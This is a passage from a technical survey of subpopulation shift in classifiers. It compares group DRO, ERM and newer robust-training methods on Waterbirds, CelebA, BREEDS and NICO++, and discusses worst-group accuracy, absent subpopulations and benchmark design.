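| CelebA | 95.1 / 91.4 | 76.4 / 61.5 | 3.3 / 8.0 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 / 81.8 | 57.8 / 49.6 | 8.1 / 12.2 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 / 81.1 | 76.0 / 74.7 | 8.1 / 9.8 |
| MetaShift | 91.3 / 91.0 | 90.6 / 90.0 | 6.3 / 3.2 |

The CelebA figures imply that about 133 of every 1,000 test photographs show blond people. ERM correctly identifies 121 of these and wrongly labels 37 others as blond. Group DRO correctly identifies 128 but wrongly labels about 80 others as blond, more than twice as many as ERM.

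Yang and colleagues call the conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision a fundamental trade-off. The table supports this for CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is much rarer than the other. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO improved both, as well as average accuracy on the balanced test set.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show which model is better at intermediate proportions. As all group shares move proportionally from their values in the CelebA test set to equal shares, overall accuracy changes linearly, falling from 95.1% to 86.9% for ERM and rising from 91.4% to 92.6% for group DRO. The two models are equally accurate 39% of the way along, where blond men make up about 10% of the target instead of 0.9%. On CivilComments, the same calculation gives 82%. As with classifiers A and B, ERM is the better choice for small shifts if all errors are equally serious.

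This assumption is a good reason to aim at an average. If a developer considers every combination of group shares equally likely, the expected share of each group is the same, and the model's expected accuracy equals its adjusted accuracy. A developer who knows more about the target can use a different average. Adjusted accuracy is also easier to measure. With four groups of 100 examples and 80% accuracy in each, its standard error is two percentage points, and it doesn't have the bias from taking a minimum.

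Even adjusted accuracy can hide a failure in one group. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, had an adjusted accuracy of 85.8% on CelebA but a worst-group accuracy of 57.8%. Good results for other groups do not help the people in that group, so worst-group accuracy is the better target when every group should have a usable system, or when some deployments may serve only one group.

### Data allocation and new training methods in 2025 and 2026

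Pan and colleagues use adjusted accuracy to decide what data to collect when a fully balanced training set would cost too much. They describe the proportions of four groups by the share of positive labels and, for each label, the fraction of examples whose attribute matches it. They estimate from the features how well the label and the attribute can be told apart, then use a Gaussian model to find the change in group shares that raises adjusted accuracy fastest. This change often differs from moving straight towards equal shares, and it gave larger gains from some starting points in experiments on synthetic, image and text data. The experiments mainly compare ways of adding data, so they don't test whether better allocation beats a tuned group DRO.

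In this model, two training sets can give nearly the same adjusted accuracy but differ more in worst-group accuracy. With equal shares, the best classifier ignores the attribute and is 92.1% accurate in every group. If the attribute matches the label in 64.5% of the training examples for each label, the best classifier gives the attribute a tenth of the weight it gives the core feature. Its accuracy is then 93.9% in the two matching groups and 89.7% in the others. Adjusted accuracy is 0.3 points lower than with equal shares, and worst-group accuracy is 2.4 points lower. However, Pan and colleagues report that directions calculated for worst-group accuracy led to similar allocations in their experiments.

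At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, presented a version of group DRO with a separate final classifier, or head, for each group. All the heads use the same features. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the risk of head $i$ on group $j$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \left[ \sum_i R_{i,i}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{i,j}(\theta) \right].$$

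The first term trains each head on its own group, and the second penalises the worst combination of head and group. At test time the group is unknown, so by default the model averages the outputs of all the heads.

The data still come from the same groups, so this adds no new test distributions, although Jeong and colleagues describe it as a larger uncertainty set. With only the second term, giving every head the same parameters would be optimal, and the objective would reduce to group DRO. Any improvement must therefore come from the first term, from averaging several heads, or from differences in how training proceeds.

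They compared the two methods over five runs, using the strong $\ell_2$ penalties from Sagawa and colleagues' protocol. Worst-group accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.4% on CelebA and from 84.1% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, or by about 3.3 and 1.6 standard errors, judging by the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.9 points respectively. The baseline is a properly regularised group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues had reached worst-group accuracies of 88.9% and 91.4% with more tuning and the adjustment for group size. The new method is about level with those results on CelebA and five points behind on Waterbirds.

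Kim and colleagues applied group DRO to TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables that reached a worst-group accuracy of only about 31% in their simulation. To classify a new row, TabPFN computes a query vector $u$ for it and a key vector $k_i$ for each labelled row, and gives the labelled rows attention weights that add up to one. The probability of a class is the total weight on rows with that label. Kim and colleagues train only a small network that multiplies each coordinate of the query by a factor, $s(u)$. The weights of two labelled rows then satisfy

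$$\log \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = (k_i - k_j) \cdot (u \odot s(u)),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For example, if the keys differ by $(1, -1)$ and the query is $(2, 2)$, the two rows get equal weight. Scaling the query by $(1.5, 0.5)$ gives the first row about 7.4 times as much weight as the second.

This changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the network. The method forms groups by clustering TabPFN's representations of the training rows within each class, so it needs no group labels. In the simulation, the median new row from a minority group placed 23% of its attention on labelled rows from its own group before training and 56% after. For majority rows, this share fell from 97% to 64%.

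Kim and colleagues report that, on five benchmarks, their method has substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than the original TabPFN and other robust methods that don't use true group labels, and that its mean group accuracy is competitive. The comparison doesn't show how close the method comes to a tuned group DRO that uses the true groups.

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, leave the networks unchanged and choose weights for combining their predictions. Instead of a limit on how far the target may be from the source, their method takes an acceptable risk $\tau$ on the reference data and minimises the rate at which risk may rise beyond it. For weights $w$, the fragility is the smallest $\kappa \geq 0$ such that

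$$R(w, q) \le \tau + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{ref})$$

for all class shares $q$, where $q_{ref}$ are the shares in the reference data. Suppose an ensemble has a risk of 0.1 on a class with a 90% share and 0.6 on a class with a 10% share. Its reference risk is 0.15, and for $\tau = 0.2$ the fragility is about 0.33. If the classes become equally common, the divergence is 0.51, so the guarantee allows a risk of up to 0.37. The actual risk would be 0.35.

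Cetinkaya and colleagues report that the method beats group DRO across their tests, which include CivilComments. They list group DRO among methods for combining models, so the comparison does not show that their method beats a network trained with well-tuned group DRO. Their guarantee covers only changes in class shares. If the share of toxic comments stays the same but more of them mention a particular identity, the divergence is zero even though the error rate can rise.

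## Subpopulations absent from the training data

Group DRO, fixed weights and last-layer retraining all learn from examples of the groups they protect. If some of the target's groups have no examples in the source, the worst-group risk limits the error on only part of the target. Let $r$ be the share of the target that comes from absent subpopulations, and let the risk be the error rate. Then

$$R_{target} \le (1-r)\,\max_g R_g + r,$$

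where the maximum is over the source groups. The first term covers the known groups in their least favourable mixture, and the second allows for an error on every case from an absent subpopulation.

For classifier B from the first section, which errs on 8% of each group, the bound at $r = 0.3$ is 0.7 × 8% + 30% = 35.6%. More robust training can't lower it much, since even a classifier with no errors on the known groups would have a bound of 30%. At $r = 1$ the bound is 100% for every classifier.

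The bound is crude, but the source data alone can't improve it. Suppose one model labels bloodhounds, Pekinese and Great Pyrenees as dogs, while another agrees about the first two breeds but labels Great Pyrenees as bears. If the source data contains no Great Pyrenees, the two models can have the same loss on every example in it. No choice of group weights then favours the first model, because the weights only multiply those losses.

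Robust training may still happen to help on new data, as topic CVaR did on hotel reviews, but only experiments can show how often.

### Building BREEDS from ImageNet

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built four image classification tasks for the case $r = 1$. They grouped similar ImageNet classes (the subpopulations, or subclasses) into superclasses, such as "dog" or "boat", and trained models to predict the superclass. They split each superclass's subclasses at random into two equal sets, one for the source and one for the target. In one task, the source dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons.

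Grouping the classes took some manual work. ImageNet classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, which puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" although they look nothing alike. Its dog branch is also 25 times as large as its cat branch, so nodes at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth. Santurkar and colleagues removed abstract nodes, moved others so that categories at the same level were about equally specific, and dropped classes that didn't fit anywhere.

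| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass (source + target) | Example superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | mammal, furniture |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | fruit, carnivore |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | ape, bear |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | fence, ball |

The distance between source and target subpopulations varies a lot within a task. In NON-LIVING-26, the source computers are laptops and desktops, and the target computers are notebooks and hand-held computers. Notebooks closely resemble the laptops in the training data. The source and target cars differ more, since the source has racing cars and the Ford Model T, while the target has police vans and ambulances.

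A few subpopulations are in odd classes. In ENTITY-30, for example, the footwear class includes a maillot (a swimsuit) in the source and a knee pad in the target, so some errors may reflect the class hierarchy rather than the model.

Santurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers to check that the source and target images of a superclass belong together visually. Each worker saw 20 source images from each of two unnamed superclasses, then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. Accuracy was only slightly lower on target images than on source images, and on ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the difference was within the confidence interval.

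Hiding the names was meant to make the workers rely on the images alone, but they could still use what they already knew. Someone who has seen gorillas and chimpanzees before will find it easy to group them with gibbons and orangutans. The human results therefore show that the tasks make sense to people, but not that people can generalise to animals they have never seen.

### What happens to accuracy on new subclasses

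Santurkar and colleagues used ERM to train six standard networks on the source images. In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30% on the target. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with the last column giving its target accuracy after they fitted a new last layer to target images.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
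| ENTITY-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| LIVING-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

These figures indicate how pessimistic the bound is. If 30% of the images encountered in use came from the LIVING-17 target and the rest from its source, ResNet-50 would have an error rate of 0.7 × 7.6% + 0.3 × 41.8%, or about 18%. The bound assumes an error on every target image, which gives 35%. The 18% is based on errors measured on particular species, though, and other absent species could be harder to classify.

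The human comparison used pairs of superclasses, so the best network in the study, DenseNet-121, was tested in the same way. It was much more accurate than the crowdworkers on source images but less accurate than they were on target images.

Networks with higher source accuracy also tended to keep a larger fraction of it on the target, but the three ResNets differed little. On LIVING-17, the versions with 18, 34 and 50 layers kept 63%, 64% and 63% of their source accuracy.

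Fitting a new last layer recovered between 58% and 81% of the accuracy ResNet-50 had lost, so the network's features were useful for subclasses it had not been trained on. The earlier experiments with last-layer retraining used balanced data from known groups, whereas here the new layer was trained on labelled images of the target subclasses, which were therefore no longer absent from the training data. The learning rate was also chosen by test accuracy, which makes the last column slightly optimistic. Networks trained entirely on target images did better still, so the source features lacked some information useful for classifying those images.

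Target accuracy also depends on how the subclasses are divided. Compared with a random split, it was higher when source and target subclasses came from the same branches of the hierarchy and considerably lower when they came from different branches. Source accuracy was about the same for every split, so a developer who tests only on source data would not notice the difference.

### Training methods that change the images

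The original BREEDS experiments did not include group DRO. They tested four methods that alter the training images to discourage a network from relying on fragile features:

- Adversarial training changes each image slightly in a direction that raises the loss.
- Erase noise covers a random block of the image.
- Gaussian noise adds random variation to the pixels.
- Stylised training replaces textures, which encourages the network to use shape.

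Adversarial training with the smaller of two perturbation sizes changed ResNet-50's target accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 points. Erase noise raised the target accuracy of the two smaller ResNets by at most 1.4 points and sometimes lowered it. Gaussian noise lowered it by 7 to 14 points, and stylised training lowered it by 11 to 16. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune these methods thoroughly and expected a different amount of Gaussian noise to do better.

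*BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift* mainly compared methods by relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. No method raised it by more than a few percentage points. Relative accuracy can also rise without benefiting users. On ENTITY-30, stronger adversarial training raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 57.3% to 58.9%, but only because source accuracy fell by more than target accuracy, which dropped from 51.2% to 51.0%.

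Adversarial training had a clearer benefit once the network's last layer was replaced. Target accuracy on NON-LIVING-26 was then 78.8%, compared with 76.6% after ordinary training. Adversarial training seems to have produced features that were slightly easier to adapt, which helps only developers who have target labels.

### Group DRO on three datasets with absent subpopulations

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues includes three datasets with absent subpopulations: Living17 (their version of LIVING-17), ImageNetBG and NICO++. ImageNetBG has nine object classes, and its test images show them against backgrounds absent from the training images. NICO++ has 60 classes and six attributes, such as grass, water and dim light. If a combination of class and attribute had fewer than 75 images, Yang and colleagues removed it from the training set and kept it for validation and testing.

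The table gives worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over three runs. The training and validation data had no attribute labels, so the methods that use groups treated each class as a group.

| Method | Living17 | ImageNetBG | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 35.0 ± 4.1 |
| Group DRO over classes | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 76.4 ± 0.2 | 31.1 ± 0.9 |
| CVaR | 27.3 ± 1.6 | 74.8 ± 0.8 | 27.8 ± 2.3 |
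| Just Train Twice | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 30.6 ± 2.3 |
| Fixed class weights | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 25.0 ± 0.0 |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 31.4 ± 0.6 | 77.7 ± 1.1 | 30.6 ± 2.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 1.8 | 38.0 ± 3.8 |

Group DRO beat ERM by 3.4 points on Living17, but this gain may be due to chance or the choice of settings. Balanced sampling beat ERM by 3.7 points, and its gain must have one of those causes, because the 17 classes were already equally common and drawing them equally often leaves the expected training mixture unchanged. Fixed weights are all equal in this case and gave exactly the same result as ERM.

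The test set also has only 100 images per class, so an accuracy of 30% on one class has a standard error of 4.6 points. The standard deviations in the table do not include this error.

Living17 has no attribute labels in this benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how well group DRO would perform with the 34 source subclasses as groups. There is little reason to expect a large improvement, because the source contains about as many bloodhounds as Pekinese, which leaves group DRO no imbalance to correct. It could still give more weight to the harder breed, but a better result on Pekinese might not carry over to papillons.

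ImageNetBG has no attribute labels either. For this dataset, the part of the benchmark that assumes known groups apparently differs only in that Yang and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the test set. This raised ERM's worst-class accuracy from 76.8% to 81.0% and group DRO's from 76.4% to 78.2%. Part of the increase comes from choosing settings and testing on the same images, which inflates accuracy. Still, ERM's 4.2-point gain is larger than any training method's gain over ERM without access to the test set.

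NICO++ has attribute labels, and with them worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for group DRO and 37.6% for ERM. Average accuracy over groups was 82.7% for group DRO and 84.0% for ERM, so most groups were easy for both methods and a few were very hard. The hardest group may not be one that was absent from training, since some of the groups that were present had few images.

Last-layer retraining with attribute labels reached only 23.7% on NICO++, which is surprising because the validation data included the combinations missing from training and should have helped. The balanced set was probably too small. If each combination contributes only as many images as the rarest one, and the rarest has two or three, the new layer has to learn 60 classes from roughly a thousand images. Balancing over the 60 classes instead gave 38.0%.

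The worst-group figures for NICO++ are also very noisy. Two of the methods that retrain the classifier scored 33.3% in all three runs. That accuracy is impossible with the intended 50 test images, so the worst group must be smaller. If it had 12 images, for example, an accuracy of 33.3% would have a standard error of 13.6 points, more than the whole range in the NICO++ column.

Balancing the features and balancing the classifier each lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points compared with ERM, averaged over datasets with absent subpopulations. Yang and colleagues conclude that there has been no progress on this kind of shift. Their results support this for the 20 methods they tested, though worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is too noisy to rule out a moderate gain.

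### New kinds of examples within a known group

Even when every group has training examples, those examples may not represent the whole group. This case lies between a change in group proportions and the absence of a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) study it in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They argue that it should be common in small groups, where a few dozen images can easily miss part of the variation.

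One study changed the smallest group between training and test in three datasets. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test set. In a set of coloured digits, the smallest group is upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in the test set.

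These changes fall outside the uncertainty set of group DRO, which keeps each group's distribution $P_g$ fixed. Jo and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose both the shares and a new distribution $Q_g$ for each group:

$$\mathcal{U} = \left\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_g q_g = 1, \; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g \right\}.$$

The condition on $W_\infty$, a version of the Wasserstein distance, limits the adversary to moving each example in $P_g$ by at most about $\varepsilon_g$ to produce $Q_g$. Distance is measured between the features that enter the network's last layer, and labels cannot change. Unlike reweighting, moving examples can produce ones that do not occur in the training set. If every $\varepsilon_g$ is zero, the adversary can choose from the same set of distributions as in group DRO.

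The radius is $\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it is larger for smaller groups. In the original Waterbirds training set, the radius is 7.9 times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The new method makes one change to group DRO's algorithm. Before computing an example's loss, it moves the example's features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss. If they end up further than $\varepsilon_g$ from where they started, it moves them back to that distance. It then uses the loss at the new features to update the group's weight and the network's parameters.

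For two classes and a linear last layer with weight vector $w$, the effect has a simple form. The worst move within the radius lowers the margin $m$ by $\varepsilon_g \|w\|$, so the logistic loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon_g \|w\|)}\right).$$

An example with a margin of 2 has an ordinary loss of 0.13, whichever group it comes from. If $\|w\|$ is 5 and $\varepsilon_g$ is 0.3 for the smallest group and 0.038 for the largest, that loss rises to 0.47 in the smallest group and 0.15 in the largest. Training then pushes the smallest group further from the decision boundary.

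This shift grows with $\|w\|$, unlike the constant shifts in the section on regularization, so its effect lasts when the features are fixed. Training the features as well can remove part of the penalty, because doubling the features and halving $w$ halves the shift without changing the predictions.

Jo and colleagues prove that the objective they minimise is an upper bound on the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{U}$. The objective can exceed that risk because the adversary may move the features to a point that no real image produces. For convex losses and fixed features, the convergence bound is the same as for group DRO. Neither result covers training the whole network jointly.

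### How much the wider uncertainty set helps

The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent, first on the original data and then with the changed group. Progressive data expansion, or PDE, starts training on a balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data. Both stages of last-layer retraining used only the training set here.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
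| Last-layer retraining | 59.8 / 28.0 | 90.2 / 89.2 | 80.7 / 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 / 65.3 | 90.3 / 84.4 | 91.0 / 56.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 / 65.9 | 90.6 / 91.7 | 89.3 / 59.8 |
| Wider uncertainty set | 73.6 / 71.8 | 90.8 / 93.7 | 90.4 / 72.1 |

PDE had the highest accuracy on the original CelebA data, but its accuracy fell 34.7 points when the blond men in the test set wore glasses. Group DRO fell 29.5 points. The new method fell considerably less, 18.3 points, but its drop was still more than half as large as either of the others.

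On the coloured digits, group DRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.2 points over three runs, which is larger than the 5.9-point gap between group DRO and the new method. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so no method is likely to score much above 75%.

On Waterbirds, with correct labels in both the original and changed versions, changing the species lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 91.7% for group DRO and from 95.1% to 93.7% for the new method. The shift is therefore mild, and it widens the new method's lead from 1.0 to 2.0 points. Before the labels were corrected in both versions, the changed group seemed easier than the original one. Jo and colleagues trace this to three species, including the western meadowlark, that the original dataset wrongly labels as waterbirds. They had corrected these labels only in the changed version.

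Correcting the labels of three species in Waterbirds raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original data by 3.5 points. That is about the same as its 3.4-point lead over upweighting in Sagawa and colleagues' first comparison, so small differences on Waterbirds should be interpreted cautiously.

The radius $\varepsilon$ has to be chosen without data from the changed group. Jo and colleagues arrange each group's training examples along a line, so that similar ones tend to be close together, and hold out the fifth at each end in turn. They then pick the $\varepsilon$ with the highest accuracy on the small group's held-out examples. On Waterbirds, one end contained more birds with long beaks and the other more with short beaks, so the procedure does imitate a change within the group. But the small group has only 56 images, so each held-out fifth has about 11, and an accuracy of 80% on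 11 images has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

A standard Wasserstein uncertainty set, with one radius for all the data and fixed group shares, did much worse at every radius tested. This supports combining the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that seabirds lie within distance $\varepsilon_g$ of the training waterfowl, which the worst-case guarantee requires. The gains could also come from the larger margins.

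### When pretraining has already covered the absent classes

A subpopulation absent from the training set may still have appeared in the network's pretraining data. Yang and colleagues started from pretrained networks on every image dataset except Living17, where they trained from scratch. A network pretrained on ImageNet would already have learned to tell Great Pyrenees from papillons, since both are ImageNet classes. Its accuracy on the Living17 target would partly measure what it had learned about them in pretraining.

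The 2025 experiments on Waterbirds have a milder form of this problem. Jo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose classes include the albatross and the pelican, two of the seabirds in their test group. The Waterbirds training set also contains seabirds on water, since only the small group changed, but it lacks seabirds on land. This may be why the change of species reduced accuracy so little. Similarly, the CelebA training set still contains people with glasses in its other groups.

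Yang and colleagues compared vision transformers on NICO++ using the same three pretraining datasets as on Waterbirds. With ERM and no attribute labels, worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after pretraining on the smaller ImageNet collection and 50.0% after pretraining on either the larger ImageNet collection or the Instagram photographs. When they used attribute labels to choose the settings, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with the smaller ImageNet collection, 48.0% with the larger one and 50.0% with the Instagram photographs.

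These differences are larger than those between training methods, although the same small test groups make them uncertain. They may have arisen because the larger collections led to features that work in unfamiliar surroundings, or because those collections contained the missing combinations. Billions of public photographs probably include most common objects on grass, near water and in dim light.

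The explanation may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, but it matters for predicting how the classifier will perform on subpopulations that are also absent from the pretraining data, such as images from a new medical scanner. Testing such predictions requires either searching the pretraining data to confirm that a subpopulation is absent or using images of things that did not exist when the data were collected.

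### What the two kinds of benchmark measure

Researchers describe both Waterbirds and BREEDS as benchmarks for subpopulation shift, but they fix different things.

| | Changed proportions, as in Waterbirds | Absent subpopulations, as in BREEDS |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The distribution within each group | The list of superclasses |
| What changes | The groups' shares | All the subclasses in each superclass |
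| Labels that help | Groups, in the training or validation data | Superclasses, for some target images |
| Usual metric | Accuracy on the worst group | Average accuracy on the target, or its ratio to source accuracy |
| What a high score supports | A claim about every mixture of the known groups | A claim about the new subclasses in the test |

The metrics can't be compared directly. ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 58.2% on the LIVING-17 target, while the worst class in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues reached 27.7% with ERM. Random guessing would give about 6% on LIVING-17, which has 17 classes, and 50% on Waterbirds. A model with 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 58% average accuracy on LIVING-17 does not necessarily handle the first kind of shift better.

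Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is a lower limit on accuracy for every mixture of its four groups, but accuracy on LIVING-17 sets no such limit for a subclass outside the benchmark, such as a fifth kind of dog. The random split in LIVING-17 does support the weaker claim that accuracy should be similar, on average, on more subclasses drawn at random from the same ImageNet branches, though new cases in an application rarely arise that way.

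Group labels also have different uses in Waterbirds and BREEDS. On Waterbirds, the training method uses them to find where the model is failing. In BREEDS, the labeled source subclasses do not appear at test time, but their labels could still help in choosing a model. A developer could hold out one breed of dog at a time and prefer the settings that do best on the breed left out, much as Jo and colleagues hold out the ends of each group.

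### From rare to absent

Santurkar and colleagues mention in a footnote that their construction can also produce milder shifts, in which source and target contain the same subclasses in different proportions. A researcher could then use the same photographs for both kinds of benchmark, and could reduce the share of some subclasses step by step until they disappear.

The dogs in LIVING-17 illustrate how missing subpopulations would affect importance weighting. Suppose the source has 2,600 dog photographs, about as many as LIVING-17, and the target contains all four breeds in equal shares. The two new breeds, Great Pyrenees and papillons, then make up half of the target.

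| Source photographs of the new breeds | Their share of the source | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 50% | 1 | 2,600 |
| 260 | 10% | 5 | 936 |
| 26 | 1% | 50 | 103 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 650 | 8 |
| 0 | 0% | undefined | none |

In theory, the problem changes completely only in the last row, where the correct weights no longer exist. But it becomes difficult earlier, because a large network can memorise 26 photographs, and the weights then lose much of their influence. With two photographs, group DRO would protect the model's performance only on those two dogs.

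The retraining experiment in BREEDS is near the other end of this range. It retrained only the last layer, using the full set of target training images, about 2,600 per superclass for LIVING-17. Far fewer images might be enough when the features are already good, since 56 per group were enough on Waterbirds. But those groups were combinations of familiar birds and backgrounds, so a breed the network has never seen may need more.
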